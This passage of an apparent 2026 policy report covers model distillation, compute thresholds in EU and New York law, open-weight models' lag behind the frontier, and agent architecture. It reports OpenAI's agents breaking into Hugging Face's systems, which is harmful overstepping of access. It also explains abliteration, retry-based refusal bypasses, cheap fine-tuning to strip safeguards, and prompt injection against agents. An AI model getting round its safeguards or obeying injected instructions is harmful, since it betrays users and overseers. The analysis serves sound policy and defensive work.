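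The other method needs only the teacher's text output. A developer sends the teacher questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student on them as ordinary text. Anyone who can use the teacher through a chat window or a paid API can do this. The student learns less from each token than it would from a list of probabilities, but when an answer sets out its reasoning, the student can also learn the intermediate steps.

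A company can hide some of this, as OpenAI did by giving o1 users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University still used o1's answers. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, they selected about 5,000 answers, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

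### What students learn from written answers

DeepSeek ran the best-known distillation experiments with R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues collected about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 worked reasoning problems, and trained six smaller open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning. They also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps with the reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero, to test whether a small model could learn as much without distillation.

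| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on all three tests, and on the AIME even the distilled 7B model did better than the 32B model trained with reinforcement learning. This may be because a teacher model can provide solutions that a small model would rarely find by itself. The experiment used only one recipe for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that small models can never learn well that way. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is more economical for small models, but that going beyond the current frontier may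 still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, needed far fewer examples. From about 59,000 questions, they chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and well written, then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reasoning and answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave for them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. It raised the model's score from 8 to 15 of the 30 AIME problems, and to 17 when a program kept the model from ending its reasoning early. Gemini solved 18. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain.

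The s1 training run took at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, assuming the chips ran at their full rated speed. That is 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold. A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so the student must have learned most of what it needed in pre-training, and the examples showed it how to use that knowledge. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10^24 operations for the 32B model. Distillation from written answers takes little compute once someone has a base model this good, and in 2025 anyone could download one.

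### Where students fall short

In DeepSeek's results, the distilled 32B model scored 7 points below R1 on the AIME and 9 points below on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge. The 1.5B model scored 51 points below R1 on the AIME. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with up to about 3 billion parameters do not consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning or from a larger teacher. These models often learned more from shorter, simpler answers.

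Narrow tests can hide such weaknesses. Erben and colleagues report that models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on good synthetic data raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent with only about 2 per cent more compute. But small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects, and Erben and colleagues cite research suggesting that this ability improves markedly only from about 1.6 billion parameters. A regulator who tests a student only on the subjects its developer trained it for will therefore overestimate its general ability. A student that has learned only one dangerous subject can still do harm, however, so its lack of general ability matters little for a rule about that danger.

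### Counting the teacher

The Llama 4 models show how much a model's compute total under the rules depends on which computation is counted. Meta distilled Maverick, one of the smaller models, from the much larger Behemoth. According to Meta's published figures, Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, while Behemoth uses 288 billion and was trained on at least 30 trillion.

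The usual formula gives 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (2.2 × 10^13), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, for training the student, Maverick, and 6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or about 5.2 × 10^25, for training the teacher, Behemoth. Behemoth also has to produce the probabilities that Maverick learns from, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token. A separate run of Behemoth over all of Maverick's text would therefore take 2 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13), or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

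| Computing | Operations | EU guidelines | New York's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Running the teacher over the student's text | 1.3 × 10^25 | Probably counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | 5.2 × 10^25 | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Total | 6.7 × 10^25 | | |

Maverick's own training took about a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Adding the compute for a separate run of the teacher would put it above the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count the compute used to generate private training data. It doesn't mention a teacher's probabilities, but they seem to qualify. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting the compute a finished teacher uses for inference, but not the compute used to train it.

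Meta avoided most of the computing that a separate run would have needed. Behemoth had to make predictions about much of the same text during its own training, so Meta used those predictions to train Maverick at the same time. Read literally, the guidelines treat the computing behind these predictions as part of training the teacher, so it doesn't count toward the student's total. A student could therefore be above or below the threshold depending on when its teacher made the predictions, even if it learned the same things from them.

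Written answers add much less to the total. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, R1 could write them all with about 3 × 10^20 operations. Even if DeepSeek discarded nine answers for each one it kept, the total would be about 3 × 10^21, less than a thousandth of the operations needed to pre-train the 32B student. Some models are trained on far more synthetic text. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4, much of it with GPT-4o, took about a quarter as much computing as the model's pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

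Erben and colleagues would have excluded synthetic data from the count if other developers could reuse it. The Commission counts such data if it is private, but counting it makes little difference for a model like s1.

### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer distilled from one of these if the student's final training run cost more than $5 million, without requiring anyone to add the teacher's operations to the student's. The definition of distillation included training on a larger model's output, so the clause applied to both methods.

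The clause was narrow. Most of the act's duties fell on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a newcomer with a single $6 million student would have had none of them. At $2 per chip-hour, the s1 training run would have cost about $14. A model distilled from another student was also outside the definition, because the teacher itself had to exceed 10^26 operations. The clause would mainly have stopped large companies from avoiding the act by moving their products into smaller distilled models, and would have done little about outsiders who copied those companies' models.

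Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the distillation clause and replaced the definition of a frontier model with one that follows California's almost word for word. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts later rounds of training, as California's does, but doesn't mention teacher models or generated data. The change seems to have been meant to make the two states' laws consistent. The clause was law for about three months, which was too short to show whether it would have worked.

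### Counting everything upstream

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that developers count all the compute they use on a project, including any used to train a teacher model for distillation. They warn that companies will otherwise move as much work as possible into whatever the rules exempt. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that companies count only the end-to-end training of the final model.

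Their principle has one large exemption for free resources that others have published, since the history of an open model is often impossible to trace and everyone already has access to its capabilities. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then leaving it out of the total, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months. Purchased answers would count too. Customers can't see how much computing those answers took, so Casper and colleagues would let customers estimate the amount. They also want a separate threshold for cost because a bill is easier to audit.

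Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million excluded the cost of R1, the model that helped teach it. This example looks weaker now than it did in early 2025, because student and teacher shared the same pre-training and R1's reasoning training added little compute. Behemoth and Maverick are a better example.

Full upstream counting works best when one company owns both models and has the records. It is much harder when the teacher belongs to a competitor, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training compute and a developer that secretly distilled their models will not declare it. The method can also mislead. If a company distils a frontier model into a tiny program that corrects spelling, the total for that program includes all of the teacher's compute, even though the program has almost none of the teacher's ability. Erben and colleagues point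 out that nobody knows how to convert the compute used on one model into the improvement it brings to another.

Someone still has to do the large training run. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that distillation saves compute when a good teacher already exists or will serve many students. A developer that would have to train a teacher for just one student does better to train the student directly.

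### Distillation without permission

Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's require permission. In September 2026 Anthropic reported close to 200 million exchanges in which it suspected Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, of collecting Claude's answers for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI has made similar accusations against individuals associated with Moonshot. The 200 million figure comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. That figure is about 250 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, so even a small share of the exchanges would be a large amount of training data.

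Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. But the accused companies have openly used American models in some of their research. The Straits Times reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Such research shows that a company uses distillation, but not that it ran a covert campaign or built its leading model that way.

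The American government has mainly responded with warnings. In July 2026, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some collection of model output could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 23 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. In September the American government publicly accused Chinese companies of such distillation. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation to bring cheap AI into factories, but do not tell companies to copy American models. Some developers have asked their own regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

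Distillation also weakens Washington's chip controls. An American company runs the teacher model on its own chips, and the Chinese developer gets the benefit through the model's text output. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

### How much copying contributes

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official offered a measurement of its effect.

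Recent attempts to block distillation provide some evidence that companies depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to collect their models' answers, and people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that this has slowed both companies. One of these sources said Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards. Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta instead. These accounts are more credible because people close to a company have little reason to exaggerate its dependence on competitors, but the sources are anonymous, and it is unclear how much of Z.AI's delay the safeguards caused.

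The causes of later delays will be harder to identify, because the November rule on rented chips took effect at almost the same time. The source at Z.AI expected that rule to push GLM-5.5 into 2027, and another at Moonshot thought that losing all overseas computing could double the usual six months between major releases. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months, but attributes it to export controls and China's own chips as well as the crackdown on distillation. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times larger. If so, the company can still improve its models through changes in design.

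One company's defences can only do so much, because a developer can switch to another company's models as teachers, as Moonshot reportedly did. These defences work best against large campaigns, which leave a pattern of accounts and queries. They would be unlikely to detect someone who collected a thousand answers, as s1's developers did. But a thousand answers only improved a model's use of what it already knew, and a frontier developer presumably needs far more.

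### What a threshold can still catch

Because a student model needs a stronger teacher, a new dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model trained with a lot of compute. A compute threshold that requires developers to notify the government and test their models still covers that model. Distillation shortens the time before others have a similar ability, but a government can use that time to warn hospitals or repair software.

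A compute threshold works much less well if it is meant to cover every model with a given ability. By the cumulative count, the s1 student has practically the same total as the Qwen model it came from, about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, although it solved twice as many AIME problems. A threshold low enough to include the student would also include the original and thousands of harmless variants. No compute threshold separates them, because the difference in ability comes from the teacher model.

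A student model may be able to surpass its teacher. A developer can combine several teachers or continue training the student with reinforcement learning, which Guo and colleagues reported brought their distilled models significant further gains. Ord's loop, in which a model learns from answers it produced using more compute, needs no outside teacher. A model below the threshold could in principle move ahead of the frontier in one of these ways, but in the DeepSeek and s1 experiments the students remained behind their teachers.

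This dependence matters for proposals to slow AI development. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They separate abilities that Chinese developers build with their own chips, people and data from those they get from the United States, including through distillation. If most of the progress came from distillation, Chinese models would stop gaining soon after their teachers stopped improving, but if most of it was homegrown, they could catch up and overtake. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to stop. It is relatively easy to stop only while the best teacher models are available solely through their developers' own services. Once a developer publishes a strong model's weights,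 anyone can run it privately, see its full output probabilities and train as many students as they like.

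## Open-weight models near the frontier

Since 2024, several companies have let anyone download models that are only months behind the best. People can run, alter and distill these models without the original developer's knowledge, so a rule can no longer rely on that developer to control their use.

### What a developer gives up

Customers of a closed model send each request to the developer's servers, where the developer can block dangerous requests, look for patterns of misuse and ban accounts. The developer can also repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy them and run the model on private machines.

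Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and the effect of this training stays in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply. A method called abliteration needs almost no training. The person using it compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and edits the weights to remove that pattern.

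The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to write working attacks on browser software. DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking exercises, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

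Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and the developer can't change or discontinue the model the hospital relies on. Some safety research is possible only with access to the weights, including some of AISI's own.

### The releases that closed the distance

Open-weight models took more than a year to match the original GPT-4 of March 2023, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came only four months after OpenAI's preview of o1.

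Chinese companies have since published most of the leading open models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that same month. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In October, Epoch AI ranked Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks.

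### From test scores to months

A simple average of test scores can't compare models from different years. The leading models now get almost everything right on the older tests, and few older models have taken the newer ones. CAISI therefore uses a method that psychologists developed for examinations. A computer estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, choosing the values that best fit the results:

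chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every additional 400 points multiplies its odds of success by ten. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time (odds of about 14 to one).

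The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many tests into one score per model, on a different scale. The original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. To express the lag in months, Epoch AI takes each day in a period and finds the best open-weight model available. It then finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was no better than that model, counts the days between the two dates, and averages these gaps over the period.

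Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. K2.6 outscored GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so going by these scores alone, it was about five months behind the frontier. The lag then grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

Epoch's own rule is more generous because the scores are uncertain. Epoch redraws its set of test results many times at random and recalculates every score. If the open model scores higher than the older model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. This gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the older model's, the average lag is six months.

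The average difference over the same period was 8 ECI points. The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, and the stricter figure probably describes the distance better. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a difference of 7 points. Epoch notes that its estimates may be too low, partly because closed developers don't always release their best models.

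### Why the estimates differ

How far V4 Pro trails American models depends heavily on the tests used. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which included tests that are not public, found it closer to GPT-5, released eight months before V4 Pro. V4 Pro outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a public set of mathematics problems, by 97 per cent to 92, but trailed it on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, by 44 per cent to 60.

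Epoch reports the same pattern and suggests that developers of open models tune them harder for public tests. CAISI has a stake in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls against China, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. It later found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similarly on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

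AISI tested the same two open models on cyber tasks. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short exercises. Both results compare release dates, so they measure the lag on the day an open model is released, when the lag is smallest.

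Open models lead in some tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws that an Israeli security company had planted in web applications, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic model and ran each model inside the company's own attack software, so it is weak evidence about the frontier as a whole.

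Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate uses data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3.

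| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI scores since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI scores in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on cyber | 4 to 7 months |
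| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's general estimate of the lag rose slightly, while AISI's estimate for cyber fell from between six and ten months in 2025, so these figures don't settle whether the lag is growing. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had observed.

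In an early check in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running arbitrary code on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

Ahmed's November 2026 figure of up to nine months is a projection. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the crackdown on distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on rented chips to hold back the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would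 be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies so closely. The lag therefore depends partly on how much American companies reveal.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its design and use, doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and has to publish a summary of the model's training data. The conditions for this exemption are looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which also requires details of how the developer obtained and processed the data. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted met that requirement.

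The European Commission's 2025 guidelines specify which kinds of monetisation disqualify a developer from the exemption, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). A licence may still qualify if it places reasonable, specific restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights.

The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. Its provider then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model. The provider can evaluate the model and assess its risks before release. But once people run copies on their own machines, the provider may never hear of a serious incident that it is supposed to report. It also cannot keep the weights secure after publishing them.

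The exemption can cover stronger models than the full duties do. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, although Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10^24, just over half the threshold, but it scores 22 ECI points above the original GPT-4. The Commission can still individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk. A foreign developer that clearly excludes the EU from its distribution may also avoid being the provider, in which case the company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider.

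### The one-third rule

Once a model's weights are public, other people can alter it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who does so generally becomes a provider if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the alteration. Further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much computing it uses.

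Suppose someone tries to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.1 405B by training it further on 10,000 examples of harmful requests with helpful answers, each 1,000 tokens long, for a total of 10^7 tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^7, or about 2.4 × 10^19 operations. A third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly 500,000 times as much. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price for renting chips, this training would cost about $17, while reaching the one-third threshold would cost about $9 million.

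The person who altered the model is far below the threshold, and Meta neither made the change nor ordered it, so nobody takes on a provider's duties for the altered version. Criminal law, which governs use, still applies to anyone who commits a crime with it.

The Commission calls one-third an indicative criterion, so it may have some room to depart from it. Changing the fraction would not help, because the modification in this example can take exactly as many operations as teaching the model to write in a regional dialect. A threshold of one-millionth of the original compute would still miss this example, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also classify hobbyists who make the dialect change as providers.

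The rule seems intended to find companies that train a model so much further that it is practically a new product, and compute is a reasonable guide to that. But removing a safeguard only gives users access to what the model could already do. To cover it, legislators would have to name the act itself, for example by forbidding people to publish versions of dangerous models without their safeguards. Websites that host models could enforce this ban on public copies but not private ones.

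### Weights that resist tampering

The problem would be smaller if developers could build safeguards that survive retraining. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated retraining attacks while they trained a model, adjusting the weights so that the attacks would fail. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then showed that small changes to the attacks could defeat such defences, and that the usual tests make such defences look more durable than they are.

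Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, because the model then has less dangerous knowledge to extract. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, removed texts on potentially dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models largely withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about biological threats, and the filtering did not visibly harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

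This resistance is impressive compared with that of earlier methods, but retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or around $10 of chip time. The results are therefore more reassuring about amateurs than about a determined group with good data. Filtering is also harder to apply to cyberattacks, because a model that can find and repair software faults already has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

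### What free weights are worth

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought gives a reason to worry less about open-weight models. When a model's ability comes from pre-training, its developer has already paid for most of it and anyone who downloads the weights gets it almost free, but when the ability comes from long reasoning, each user has to pay for the computing again. Ord expects this to make open-weight models less useful to ordinary users and less dangerous. The same applies to stolen weights, because a thief would still have to pay for inference.

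The largest open models are hard to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 AI chips for serving it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. The lag in months therefore understates the gap for someone with a single machine. Most people will use K3 through hosting companies, which can monitor requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can.

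Cost is less of an obstacle for someone planning a single attack. AISI calculates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

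### Release as a single decision

Publishing a model's weights is still one of the easiest events for a regulator to observe. A known company does it on a known date and has full control of the file until then. A government can require tests before that date or forbid the release of models that fail them. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. OpenAI has also shown that a company can release the weights of some models while keeping its best ones closed. The larger of its gpt-oss models scored 141 on the ECI, and two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.

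Such a rule works only if it applies to the company concerned. Moonshot didn't need permission from the British or American government to publish K3. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that even the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models doesn't appear to cover open ones. A national rule can stop that country's companies from publishing dangerous weights, but people there can still download weights that someone published elsewhere, and no government can recall the copies.

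This makes a much stronger case for an international agreement than for giving up on release as a feature that rules rely on. Only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, so an agreement would have to bind only them and the states where they operate. But it would have to include China, whose companies gain customers and influence by publishing their weights.

Without an agreement, governments and defenders can still use the lag to prepare. AISI estimates that this gives them four to seven months to prepare for cyberattacks. They need that time because attackers with open models already exploit the delay before software is repaired. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

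Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders more than attackers. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and he says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated. He says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

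## Agents: when risk depends on the system around the model

Most companies that build agents rent or download another developer's model and write the software that lets it act. A regulator who tests the model before release therefore examines only part of the product people will use. If the other parts add a lot of ability, or determine how much damage a mistake can do, the model may be the wrong unit to regulate.

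### The parts of an agent

Suppose a bookkeeping company sells an agent that pays its customers' bills, using a model rented from another firm. When an invoice arrives by email, a program sends the text to the model with instructions and a list of available tools. The model can only produce text, so it replies with a request, such as a search of past payments to that supplier. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the model requests a payment and the program sends the order to the bank.

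| Part | What it adds | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reading, planning and recovering from errors | The developer that trained it |
| Scaffold | The loop, the instructions, and checks on the model's work | The agent's builder |
| Tools | Actions such as searching the web, running code or sending a payment | The builder and outside companies |
| Permissions | No skill, but access to accounts and data | The customer, within the options the builder offers |
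| Memory | Facts from earlier tasks, such as a supplier's bank details | The builder designs it and the customer's data fills it |
| Other agents | Division of work, and dealings with other companies | Sometimes a stranger |

Control is less divided in some products. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, writes the scaffold and can see how people use it, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents. By contrast, HubSpot, a business software company, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure the agents. HubSpot can't inspect the models or anticipate every use, and its customers can't see how the models work either. No developer has much control over outside tools. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so adding someone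 else's tool takes little work.

An agent's permissions affect its risk even when the model's ability stays the same. The bill-paying agent needs the same skill to prepare a payment for a person to approve as to send the money itself, but an error can empty the account only if the agent can send money without approval. An attacker can also cause such an error through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an invoice or a web page, so that the model treats them as instructions from its user. In 2025, security researchers showed that web pages could make Comet, the browser agent of the search company Perplexity, carry out commands in this way.

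### Gains with the model held fixed

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to measure how much people can improve a finished model. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement, as Epoch AI later did for reasoning training. In one case, researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching the smaller model to use the tools took about 0.1 per cent of its original training compute. An agent scaffold called LATS improved results on a programming test by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would have. It required no further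 training, but it used about 80 times as much computing per answer.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains they estimated were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold, consistent with the estimates behind Heim and Koessler's safety margin.

Tools also helped later models. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without them, with the same training compute. Epoch expected the gap between a model on its own and a well-designed system to widen as system design improved.

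The evidence since then is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores for the same models under different scaffolds on SWE-bench, a software repair test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent of the problems, depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. The range narrowed partly because high scores have less room to differ, but the odds of success also varied less. They were about 2.3 times as high with the best scaffold as with the worst for the older model, and about 1.3 times as high for the newer ones, where some of the gap may come from differences between Opus 4 and 4.5. Other recent models still show larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 percentage points for Grok 4 when xAI's own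 scaffold replaced a standard one.

Researchers disagree about whether scaffolds or models matter more. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models under several scaffolds and records what each run costs. After they adjusted for price and test, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models under three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks and reaches nearly the opposite result. The model explained 2.7 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.3 per cent. Task difficulty accounted for most of the explained variation.

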